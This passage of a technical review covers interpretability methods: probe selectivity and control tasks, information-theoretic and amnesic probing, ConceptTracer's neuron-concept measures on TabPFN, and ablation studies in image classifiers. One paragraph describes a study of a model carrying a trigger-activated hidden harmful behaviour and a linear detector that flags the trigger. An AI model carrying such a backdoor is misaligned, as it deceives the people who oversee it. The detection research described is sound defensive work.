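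The example proves that mixed cells can be necessary when later neurons only add up their inputs, but it doesn't prove that real brains depend heavily on them. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* (2022) found only limited nonlinear selectivity in both the prefrontal and the parietal cortex, though more in the prefrontal. Injecting muscimol can't show how much the brain depends on mixed cells, because the drug silences mixed and cleanly tuned cells together.

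### What each method can show

Recordings show what information a cell carries, but the brain may not use all of it. For instance, neurons in the visual cortex are consistently tuned to certain artificial differences between the two eyes' images that produce no coherent impression of depth. Choice probability is also hard to interpret because the activity may be a result of the decision rather than a cause. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (2026) tries to separate these possibilities by comparing choice-related signals before and after silencing nearby neurons, and links different sources to different frequency bands of the electrical signal.

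A lesion or a drug shows whether performance suffers when an area stops working. Performance can suffer even if the computation happens elsewhere, because the loss can disturb other areas that rely on input from the damaged or silenced one. If performance stays normal, other cells may have compensated. With daily practice, the monkey with the small MT lesion returned to its old thresholds within a week. Another monkey, which lost all of MT on one side, also improved after the first week but never fully recovered. Because performance can recover, the first trials after a lesion are the most informative, and an average over many sessions can hide a real effect.

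Stimulation shows that extra activity in some cells is enough to change a judgement. However, the current can also travel along nerve fibres and activate connected areas. Katz and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier experiment in which stimulating LIP influenced monkeys' decisions. Training can also teach an animal to use activity that may not have guided its behaviour before. After thousands of trials, monkeys can learn to detect weak currents in every visual area tested, with thresholds from about 6 microamperes in the primary visual cortex to 11 in the inferotemporal cortex.

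Ablation in an artificial network avoids some of these problems. A researcher can remove exactly one unit, and if the weights stay fixed, the network can't learn to do without it. Existing redundancy, such as a duplicate of unit B, can still hide the unit's importance. If the researcher retrains the network after the ablation, it has the same opportunity to recover that the monkeys had.

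## Selectivity of probes: control tasks and their critics

Like a recording from a brain, a probe shows what information is available, but not whether anything uses it. A probe also learns from labelled examples, which makes its accuracy hard to interpret. If a probe tells nouns from verbs with 97% accuracy, the activations may already separate the two, or the probe may use the activations only to recognise each word and have learned from its training examples that "table" is usually a noun. Hewitt and Liang introduced *probe selectivity* to help tell these cases apart.

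### How to build a control task

Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, a language model from 2018 that turns each word of a sentence into a list of activations, the word's *representation*, which also depends on the surrounding words. Their main task was part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags such as "singular noun". The matching *control task* takes five steps:

1. List every distinct word, or *word type*, in the collection of sentences.
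2. Draw one tag at random for each word type, with the same probabilities as in the real data.
3. Give every occurrence of a word the tag of its type, whatever the sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same representations to predict these tags.
5. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy of the probe trained on the real tags. The difference is the probe selectivity.

For the sentences "The run ended" and "They run home", the tags might be:

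| Word | The | run | ended | They | run | home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | determiner | noun | verb | pronoun | verb | adverb |
| Control tag | verb | preposition | noun | noun | preposition | adjective |

The control tag of "run" is the same in every sentence, while its real tag depends on the sentence. ELMo can't have learned the control tags, because they are random and played no part in its training. A probe can learn them only by recognising each word from its representation and memorising its tag. Its accuracy can't exceed the share of test words that also occur in the probe's training sentences, plus correct guesses on the rest.

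The results for the first of ELMo's two context-dependent layers, in percent, were:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

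The probe with a large hidden layer beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by 21.6 points on the control tags, though even the linear probe memorised a lot. The larger probe's slightly higher accuracy on the real tags is therefore poor evidence that it finds more grammar in ELMo.

Dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, was the most popular way to keep probes simple. It made the linear probe more selective but the probe with a hidden layer slightly less selective. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units worked much better and barely reduced accuracy on the real tags.

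Selectivity and accuracy conflict more on the harder task of finding the word that each word grammatically depends on. For the control version, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules, which attach the word to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, had an accuracy of 89.0% and a selectivity of 6.6. A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3%, but its selectivity was −0.7, so it did better on the random rules than on the real grammar. Hewitt and Liang accept that one might still prefer the second probe here, since the simpler one seems unable to extract some information about sentence structure.

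### Which layer knows more grammar?

Earlier studies had found that probes tag words more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang compared both layers with an untrained network that combines the same word representations at random. The results for the linear probe were:

| Representation | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
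| First layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Judged by probe accuracy alone, ELMo's second layer is barely better than the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the untrained network and the first layer get more help from recognising individual words, which is harder to do from the second layer. If so, a probe on the second layer has to rely more on what ELMo learned about grammar.

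But the second layer's higher selectivity comes entirely from its lower score on the control task. From the first layer to the second, accuracy falls by 0.6 points on the real tags and by 6.0 points on the control tags. A layer can therefore be more selective just because words are harder to recognise from it, without representing parts of speech any better.

Probe selectivity depends on both the probe and the representation. It isn't a property of a neuron, although some researchers use probes to rank single neurons. ConceptTracer, however, cites Hewitt and Liang for a selectivity measure that does describe neurons.

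Selectivity also doesn't measure whether the network uses the information a probe finds. Suppose the photographs in the toy cat network show four breeds of cat and four of dog, all equally often, and the control task's random labels happen to be 1 for two breeds of each animal and 0 for the others. A probe on unit A identifies cats with 100% accuracy but can't tell breeds apart, so it scores 50% on the control task and its selectivity is 50 points. Yet unit A has a weight of 0, so it has no effect on the output.

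### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a probe should be simple or selective. In their view, the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between the tags $T$ and the representations $R$, which is how much the representations reduce uncertainty about the tags:

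$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\geq\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about a word's tag before seeing the representation, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty after seeing it. $H(T \mid R)$ cannot be computed directly, but the loss of a trained probe $q$, written $H_q(T \mid R)$, is never smaller. Subtracting any probe's loss from $H(T)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the information the representation carries about the tag, and the best probe gives the tightest bound. For English, the uncertainty was 3.61 bits per word and the best probe's loss was 0.23 bits, so the representations carry at least 3.38 bits about the tag. A worse probe with a loss of 0.6 bits would have given a lower bound of only 3.01 bits.

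On this view, it makes no difference whether a probe "learned the task" or found the tags in the representation. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why a probe should be penalised for memorising, since knowing words is part of knowing a language. They point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the label a word had in training, or the most common label if the word is new.

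The argument is sound if the goal is to measure mutual information. But Pimentel and colleagues themselves prove that mutual information can't reveal much about a language model. As long as a model gives different sentences different representations, one can in principle recover the sentence from its representations, so they contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of the language rather than of the model.

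Pimentel and colleagues' experiments with BERT show that real probes are far from perfect. As a baseline they used fastText, which gives a word the same representation in every sentence. BERT's representations should carry at least as much information, because they depend on both the word and its context. But for part-of-speech tags, the probes found more information in BERT's representations than in fastText's in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, the loss was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Probes with limited training data evidently measure how easy it is to extract information as well as how much there is. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that future work should define ease of extraction more precisely, which puts their position closer to Hewitt and Liang's than their criticism suggests.

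*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that changing the labels, as Hewitt and Liang do, and changing the representations, as Pimentel and colleagues do, are equivalent if the control is random. It recommends using one of these controls to choose probes, rather than relying on their loss on the real task alone.

### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a measure of ease. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first small block without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total length of the message is

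$$L = t_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible tags, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probability that a probe trained on the first $t_i$ tags assigns to the tags $y$ in the next block, given their representations $x$.

For example, with four possible tags, an uncompressed tag takes 2 bits. Once a probe gives each correct tag a probability of 0.9, a tag takes about 0.15 bits. If the probe guesses uniformly for the first ten tags and then reaches 0.9, 100 tags take about 20 + 14 = 34 bits. With a second probe that guesses for the first 50 tags, they take about 100 + 8 = 108 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the second needs many more examples to get there.

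Voita and Titov used ELMo and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Message lengths are in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Length, real tags | Length, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word layer, no context | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word layer, the probe is more accurate on the random control tags than on the real tags, but the control tags take a much longer message to encode. Voita and Titov tried ten probe sizes and depths on this layer. The control tags had higher accuracy in eight of them and a longer message in all ten. A second way of computing the length, which directly includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave similar results. This method also prunes the probe during training, and on the word layer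 it cut the two hidden layers to 33 and 49 units for the real tags, compared with 214 and 137 for the control tags.

ELMo's first layer ranks above its second by message length but below it by probe selectivity. Message length for the real tags measures how easy it is to learn parts of speech from a layer, while selectivity also depends on how easy it is to recognise words. Message length is therefore the better guide to which layer makes parts of speech more accessible. It still depends on the kind of probe and the amount of data to send, and it doesn't show whether the model uses the information either.

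### A probe that is both the most and the least selective

Hewitt and Liang's interpretation assumes that success on a control task is the probe's own doing. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this with a probe that adds no classifier to the model. They gave GPT-2 a sentence followed by one of its words, and trained only a prefix, a series of artificial tokens in front of the text, so that GPT-2 itself would produce the word's tag. They ran the same tests on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights:

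| Probe | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, control tags | Selectivity | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| With hidden layers | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Linear | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 | 38.84% | 35.76% |

By Hewitt and Liang's measure, prompting is the least selective of the three. But when the model's weights are random, prompting does hardly better than always guessing the most common tag, which gives 12.58% on the real tags and 6.58% on the control tags. Prompting therefore ranks first on this second check, which is also common, because it learns the least on its own.

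Control accuracy falls from 74.48% to 7.66% when the model changes, so it cannot measure only the probe's ability to memorise. Li and colleagues conclude that it also depends on the representation. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers had already suggested this, though the effect there was far smaller. The prefix works through the whole of GPT-2, so it can probably use the trained model's ability to recognise words, which a random model lacks. Selectivity is therefore still useful for comparing similar probes on the same representation, but it is hard to interpret when the kind of probe or the model changes.

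### Information that a task cannot use

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, asked whether a network represents only the properties that its task requires. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help to tell one answer from another. In similar versions, either every subject or every object was singular. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on equally large random samples of the full data.

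Probes then predicted the property for new sentences, where guessing would give 50%. The results for one of the networks, which averages its activations over the words of a sentence, were:

| Property | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.93% | 82.79% |
| Number of the subject | 79.53% | 78.81% |
| Number of the object | 76.11% | 75.48% |

The probes did almost equally well whether or not the property could have been useful. The key words in the probes' test sentences did not appear in the sentences they were trained on, so memorising words can't explain the result.

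Much of the information came from the networks' initial word representations, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random representations instead, accuracy for tense fell to about 63%, but it was still above chance and nearly the same in both versions.

Another experiment used an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b". The letter "c" was inserted at random into half of the strings and had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in networks with fewer hidden units. Networks with spare capacity seem to keep information from the input even when the task doesn't require it. This is a serious problem for inferring what a task requires from what a probe detects, and no control task can fix it, because the information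 really is in the network.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use more directly by removing a property from BERT's representations and checking whether BERT could still predict words. They train a linear probe for the property and remove the direction it relies on. For a probe with a single direction $w$, the representation $h$ becomes

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

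If $h$ is (3, 4) and $w$ is (1, 1), removing the direction of $w$ from $h$ gives (−0.5, 0.5), and the probe's weighted sum is then always 0. The property may still be predictable from other directions, so researchers train a new probe, remove its direction too, and repeat until a linear probe does no better than guessing the most common label. This method is a form of ablation in which the unit removed is a set of directions instead of a neuron.

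Removing many directions does damage whatever they carry. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT's word predictions were 94% accurate. (In this version of the test, BERT could see the word it had to predict.)

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
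|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes find phrase boundaries far more accurately than chance, yet removing information about those boundaries from BERT's representations did not hurt its performance. Removing part-of-speech information did much more harm than removing random directions. The evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations is weaker than Elazar and colleagues suggest, because removing 738 of a representation's 768 directions at random did almost as much harm as removing information about those relations.

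Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removing a property. Six properties are too few to rule out a general relationship, but the phrase boundaries alone show that high accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model uses the property.

The results changed somewhat when Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy from about 57% to 33%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 55%. Accuracy fell most on small grammatical words. It dropped from 78% to 4% on conjunctions such as "and", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Removing information about where phrases end now lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions, so BERT may make slight use of this information when it has to guess a word from context.

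The method can overstate or understate how much a model relies on a property. It can overstate this because a removed direction may also carry information that merely correlates with the property. To check, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output step. Performance recovered fully for most properties but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing those had also removed other information. They call this check "selectivity" too, but warn readers not to confuse it with Hewitt and Liang's measure. The method can understate reliance because it removes only what a linear probe can find. Barez and colleagues add that unchanged performance doesn't prove that the information is unused, since the model may have another copy or another route to the answer, as with unit B and its duplicate.

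### Control tasks in 2026

Researchers still use control tasks, but often adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They copied activations from single points in the reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer became correct. They then used a linear probe to predict this outcome from the copied activation alone.

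A probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position in the reasoning, because activations from early positions are more often labeled as successes. The first control gives each position one random label, much as Hewitt and Liang gave one to each word type. The second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but breaks any other link between activation and label.

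Mehrafarin and Konstas measured the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random successful activation than to a random unsuccessful one, which is the same calculation as choice probability. For LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the average over 25 tasks was 0.84 for the real labels, 0.62 for the first control and 0.55 for the second. Position therefore explains only a small part of the probe's success. The results for Qwen 2.5 were similar, except on one causal judgement task, where the probe scored 0.52, slightly worse than its first control.

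Some controls with random labels are less informative. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) probed language models for whether two countries share a border, and made its control task by shuffling the answers among the pairs of countries. Memorising the training pairs could not help the probe with new pairs, so control accuracy was always close to 50%. For BERT, accuracy was 86% and selectivity was 34 points, but this selectivity measured little more than how far the probe was above chance. A control task tests memorisation only if something the probe can memorise, such as a word or a position, occurs in both the training and the test data.

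Barez and colleagues recommend in their 2026 survey that probing studies report control tasks, use the simplest probe that works, and use an intervention such as amnesic probing or activation patching to test any claim that the model uses the decoded information. For some purposes, decodable information is enough. The survey describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. A simple linear detector told prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly, although the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. Such a detector can flag prompts that contain the trigger even if the model never uses the direction that the detector reads.

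## Saliency and selectivity as statistical association with a concept

Part of a probe's accuracy can come from the probe's own training. Knauer and colleagues avoid this problem with ConceptTracer, a tool that doesn't use a probe. It calculates how strongly each neuron's activation is associated with a *concept*, which is a yes-or-no label such as whether a patient has heart failure. The strength of this association is the neuron's saliency for the concept. The neuron's selectivity for the concept is that concept's share of the neuron's total saliency. Knauer and colleagues cite Simonyan and colleagues for "saliency", Hewitt and Liang for "selectivity", and the neuroscience textbook by Kandel and colleagues for both words. The measures have less in common with these works than a reader might expect from the citations.

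### Mutual information between a neuron and a concept

ConceptTracer measures association by mutual information, which Pimentel and colleagues estimated for whole representations. For a single neuron, it is the uncertainty about a concept's label, $H(B)$, minus the uncertainty that remains once the neuron's activation is known. Suppose half of the inputs contain the concept, so $H(B)$ is 1 bit, and a neuron is on for 80% of the inputs with the concept and 20% of those without it. Knowing whether the neuron is on leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits.

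Mutual information is low for rare concepts, even when a neuron detects them perfectly. If a label applies to one input in a hundred, its entropy $H(B)$ is only 0.08 bits, so a neuron that is on for exactly those inputs has a mutual information of 0.08 bits with the label. Dividing by $H(B)$ turns this into 1. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023), which studies image models whose units should each represent a single property, normalises mutual information this way. Knauer and colleagues state that their normalised version runs from 0 to 1, but not what they divide by.

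Mutual information detects associations of any shape. Suppose a neuron's activation is always 1 when a concept is present, and 0 or 2 equally often when it is absent. Both averages are 1, so the class selectivity index is 0, even though the activation fully determines whether the concept is present. Mutual information also does not depend on the direction of the association. A neuron has a saliency of 1 whether it is active exactly when the concept is present or silent exactly when the concept is present.

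Mutual information is harder to estimate than an average. Sorting activations into bins is simple, but *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* shows that the result can depend heavily on the choice of bins, and instead uses a method based on each data point's nearest neighbours. Small samples also push estimates up, as *Information-Theoretical Analysis of the Neural Code in the Rodent Temporal Lobe* notes for recordings from neurons. Chance patterns in a small sample look like information, and mutual information has no negative values to cancel them out.

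### The two formulas

With $\hat I$ for the estimated normalised mutual information, $a_i$ for the activations of neuron $i$ and $b_j$ for the labels of concept $j$, ConceptTracer defines

$$\text{saliency}(a_i, b_j) = \hat I(a_i, b_j)$$

$$\text{selectivity}(a_i, b_j) = \frac{\text{saliency}(a_i, b_j)}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} \text{saliency}(a_i, b_c)}$$

where $C$ is the number of concepts. If a neuron's saliencies for three concepts are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, its selectivity for the first is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. If they are 0.03, 0 and 0, its selectivity for the first is 1, although its activation says almost nothing about that concept or any other.

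ConceptTracer plots saliency against selectivity because either score can be misleading on its own. It marks the *Pareto front*, the set of neuron-concept pairs for which no other pair scores higher on one measure without scoring lower on the other.

### Emergency department records

Knauer and colleagues tried the tool on TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables. Given rows with known outcomes, it predicts the outcomes of new rows without further training. Each row was a visit to the emergency department of a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019, described by 64 features such as vital signs, earlier admissions and existing illnesses. The task was to predict death in hospital, transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, either of these, or admission to hospital.

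Knauer and colleagues recorded 192 activations in each of 24 layers, for a total of 4,608 neurons. The concepts were diagnosis codes at three levels of detail. For example, R stands for signs and symptoms, R57 for shock and R570 for cardiogenic shock. At the two finer levels, many codes applied to only a few visits, or just one, so they dropped every code with fewer than 100 cases. That left 354 concepts at the finest level, 282 at the middle level and 24 at the top.

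The finest level alone has about 1.6 million neuron-concept pairs. If none of the associations were real, a test with the usual 5% threshold would still flag about 82,000 of them. ConceptTracer deals with this in three steps:

1. *Shuffle.* It reassigns the diagnoses among the visits at random, many times, and recalculates both measures. Each visit receives another visit's complete set of diagnoses, so diagnoses that tend to occur together still do. A pair's p-value is the share of shuffles in which its value is at least as high as the real one.
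2. *Compare with the maximum.* To correct for the number of pairs, it compares each real value with the highest value that any pair reached in each shuffle. If the highest value exceeds 0.2 in 5% of shuffles, a saliency has to be above about 0.2 to count as significant.
3. *Combine.* It merges the corrected p-values for saliency and selectivity into one with a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smaller p-value by the number of tests, here two.

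A low combined p-value shows only that at least one of the two measures is above chance. For example, if the corrected p-values are 0.01 for saliency and 0.60 for selectivity, the combined value is 0.02, although the selectivity is consistent with chance. To show that both measures are above chance, one would have to use the larger p-value. *A novel joint analysis framework improves identification of differentially expressed genes* draws the same distinction for genes tested in several datasets. ConceptTracer also displays the separate p-values, so a user can require both to be low.

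The combined p-value was a bigger problem in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, which studied an older TabPFN with 2,304 neurons. A neuron's saliency depended only on its rank among all neurons for a concept, so the top neuron always got the maximum score, however little information it carried. The lowest possible p-value for saliency was 1/2,304. The correction multiplied this by twice the number of pairs, which always gave more than 1, so only selectivity could make a result significant. The best pair was significant on two of the four tasks. ConceptTracer clearly improves on this by using the mutual information itself instead of the neuron's rank.

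### What the significant neurons respond to

Knauer and colleagues reported that fewer than 1% of the neurons were significantly salient and selective for some concept. The pairs on the Pareto front came from early, middle and late layers. For instance, neuron 162 in layer 0 was associated with a group of fluid and electrolyte disorders. Its saliency for a related diagnosis, loss of fluid volume, was 0.12 lower. Neuron 145 in layer 22 was associated with circulatory diseases in general. Among patients with these diseases, irregular heartbeat and high blood pressure were two of the four input features that shared the most information with the neuron's activation.

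These neurons may mostly pass on input features from the table. Existing fluid and electrolyte disorders are an input feature, and a neuron in layer 0 is very close to the input. Shuffling the diagnoses breaks their link with the input features as well as with the neurons, so any neuron that carries a feature related to a diagnosis can pass the shuffling test, even in a network with random weights. Running the same analysis on an untrained TabPFN would show how many of the associations depend on training.

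Knauer and colleagues also compared their search with sparse probes, which select one neuron per concept. The probes missed the most selective neuron-concept pairs, so the researchers conclude that finding these pairs requires an exhaustive search. But a probe selects the neuron that best predicts a concept, regardless of what else that neuron responds to. And because the exhaustive search covers every pair a probe could select, no probe could have found a pair that scored higher on ConceptTracer's measures.

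### How the list of concepts changes selectivity

The significant pairs formed two clusters, with higher selectivity for the 24 broad concepts and lower selectivity for the finer ones. Knauer and colleagues attribute this to the formula. A neuron with the same saliency for every concept has a selectivity of 1/24, or 0.042, at the top level and 1/354, or 0.003, at the finest. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* uses the same kind of ratio for the concept with the highest share, but rescales it so that an even spread gives 0:

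$$\frac{\text{selectivity} - 1/C}{1 - 1/C}$$

Rescaling doesn't remove the effect of a long list, however. Suppose a neuron has a saliency of 0.30 for one concept and 0.01 for each of the others:

| | 24 concepts | 354 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity, even spread | 0.042 | 0.003 |
| Selectivity, one strong association | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| The same, rescaled | 0.55 | 0.08 |

The neuron is equally specialised in both columns, but 353 tiny associations add up to far more than the strong one. Some of these tiny associations may not be real, since small samples inflate every estimate. Selectivities are therefore comparable only when they are computed over the same list of concepts.

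Overlap between concepts also affects a unit's selectivity. Many patients with heart failure have high blood pressure, so a neuron that responds only to heart failure will carry some information about blood pressure, which lowers its selectivity. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) handles this with *conditional mutual information*, the information a unit gives about one concept when all the others are already known. This would work for heart failure and high blood pressure, but it fails when concepts are nearly synonymous. If a list contains the same diagnosis under two names, knowing one leaves nothing to learn about the other, so even a perfect detector of that diagnosis scores zero on both.

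A good measure should also distinguish a neuron that responds to heart failure from one that responds to circulatory disease in general. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures of how well a concept describes a neuron. They either removed half of a concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow, or added random labels to double their number, which makes it too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five passed, including correlation, and most failures involved rare concepts.

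They didn't test plain mutual information, but one can calculate how it behaves in an ideal case. For a neuron that is on for exactly the 1% of inputs that contain a concept, the mutual information divided by the uncertainty about the labels falls from 1 to 0.78 when half the labels are missing, and to 0.43 when there are twice as many labels. ConceptTracer's saliency, normalised this way, would thus pass both tests for an ideal neuron. Real neurons are noisier, and a measure that passes for ideal neurons can still do badly on real ones.

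### The definitions in the cited works

Simonyan and colleagues define saliency as the gradient of one output with respect to the pixels of one image, so it estimates how changing a pixel would affect that output. ConceptTracer's saliency describes a neuron over a whole dataset. Its formula includes neither the network's output nor a change to the network, so deleting every layer above the neuron would not affect the saliency value.

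Hewitt and Liang's selectivity compares two tasks for one probe and can be negative, while ConceptTracer's compares many concepts for one neuron and is never negative. ConceptTracer's closest equivalent to a control task is shuffling the diagnoses. Unlike control task labels, shuffled diagnoses leave nothing to memorise, but ConceptTracer doesn't need to test for memorisation because it trains no probe.

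In the textbook by Kandel and colleagues, salience is how much a stimulus stands out to a viewer, which has little to do with mutual information. ConceptTracer's selectivity is much closer to response selectivity in neuroscience, because both compare a single unit's activity across different conditions. Neuroscientists have also long used mutual information, and Timme and Lapish (2018) recommend it in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* because it can capture nonlinear relationships.

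### From association to use

ConceptTracer is a good way to narrow down which neurons to examine, for example when looking for a bias. It can score thousands of neurons from recorded activations alone, whereas sparse autoencoders require training a second network. It will miss concepts that no single neuron represents, like the class in the network of units D and E, where each unit has a mutual information of 0 with the class but the two together have 1 bit. Knauer and colleagues propose to extend the tool with a method that separates such joint information from information that is unique to one neuron or duplicated in several.

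A high saliency doesn't show that the network can use the information, even for a neuron with a strong outgoing connection. Suppose we flip unit B in the cat network, so that it is 0 on cats and 1 on dogs, and keep the weights the same. Its mutual information with "cat" is still 1 bit, but cats now score 3 and dogs score 5, so the network misclassifies every photograph.

Something similar can happen in TabPFN. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) disabled part of its first block and tested a probe trained on a later layer of the intact network. The probe's accuracy fell by 37.6 points. A probe retrained on the altered activations still recovered the classes better than chance, so some of the information had survived in a form that the rest of the network couldn't use.

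In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call the earlier evidence on concept neurons correlational and intervene on attention heads instead. In the first layer of a TabPFN model that had to calculate $a \times b + c$, two heads focused their attention equally narrowly. Ablating one had an effect of 0.076 standard deviations, the largest for any head in any layer, while ablating the other had almost no effect. This is a different kind of selectivity from ConceptTracer's, and the tasks were artificial, but the result shows that a selective component of TabPFN can be dispensable.

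Testing whether neuron 145 matters for a prediction requires changing its activation, for example to its average or to its value for another patient, and measuring how much the predicted risk changes. Making the same change to neurons with low saliency in that layer would show whether the effect is unusual. Linking the effect to the concept would also require checking that it is larger for patients with circulatory disease than for others. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (2018), Amjad, Liu and Geiger ran a simpler test of this kind by ranking neurons by their mutual information with the class and then ablating them.

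## Ablation and retraining experiments in image classifiers

In the toy cat network, unit A identifies cats perfectly but has no effect on the output. To find out how common such units are in real image classifiers, researchers have measured both the selectivity of individual units and the effect of ablating them. In a much-cited 2018 test, selective units mattered no more for overall accuracy than other units, but later experiments showed that they can matter a great deal for particular classes. Ablation also can't show whether a network needed selective units to learn, so some researchers changed the training instead.

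### Selectivity compared with the effect of ablation

Morcos and colleagues tested a fully connected network for MNIST digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. For each unit, they computed the class selectivity index on test images, set the unit's activation to zero, and recorded how much the network's error on test images rose. They then ranked the units by selectivity and by this rise in error, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

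The correlation was 0.095 for the MNIST network, and removing many of the highly selective units had almost no effect. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing selective feature maps tended to do less damage than removing unselective ones. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective maps did no more damage than removing others.

Depth alone could produce a negative correlation between selectivity and ablation damage, because in the two convolutional networks selectivity rose from layer to layer and ablations did more damage in early layers than in late ones. Morcos and colleagues therefore also computed the correlation within each layer. Most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and selectivity and damage were unrelated in the later layers.

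The selectivity index underrates units that carry information about many classes, so the tests were repeated with mutual information. Mutual information also predicted ablation damage poorly, although the results were less consistent. In the CIFAR-10 network, mutual information and damage seemed somewhat related in the very early and very late layers.

They also compared each filter's selectivity with its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Earlier pruning research had found that the L1 norm predicts the effect of removing a filter, so if selectivity predicted it too, the two should be correlated. They were uncorrelated in the ImageNet network and negatively correlated in the CIFAR-10 network. This is weaker evidence than the ablations, because two imperfect predictors of the same thing need not be correlated. In the comparison by Molchanov and colleagues, weight size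 poorly predicted the effect of actually removing filters in one of two classifiers. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) studies single weights rather than neurons, despite its title, and finds that the largest weights matter most individually but that the smaller ones matter a lot as a group.

Most of the 2018 paper is instead about why some networks do well on new images and others only memorise their training set. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on partly shuffled labels, which forces them to memorise, and these networks lost accuracy much faster as units were removed than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks with the same design trained without shuffled labels, the five that did best on new images also tolerated ablation better than the five that did worst.

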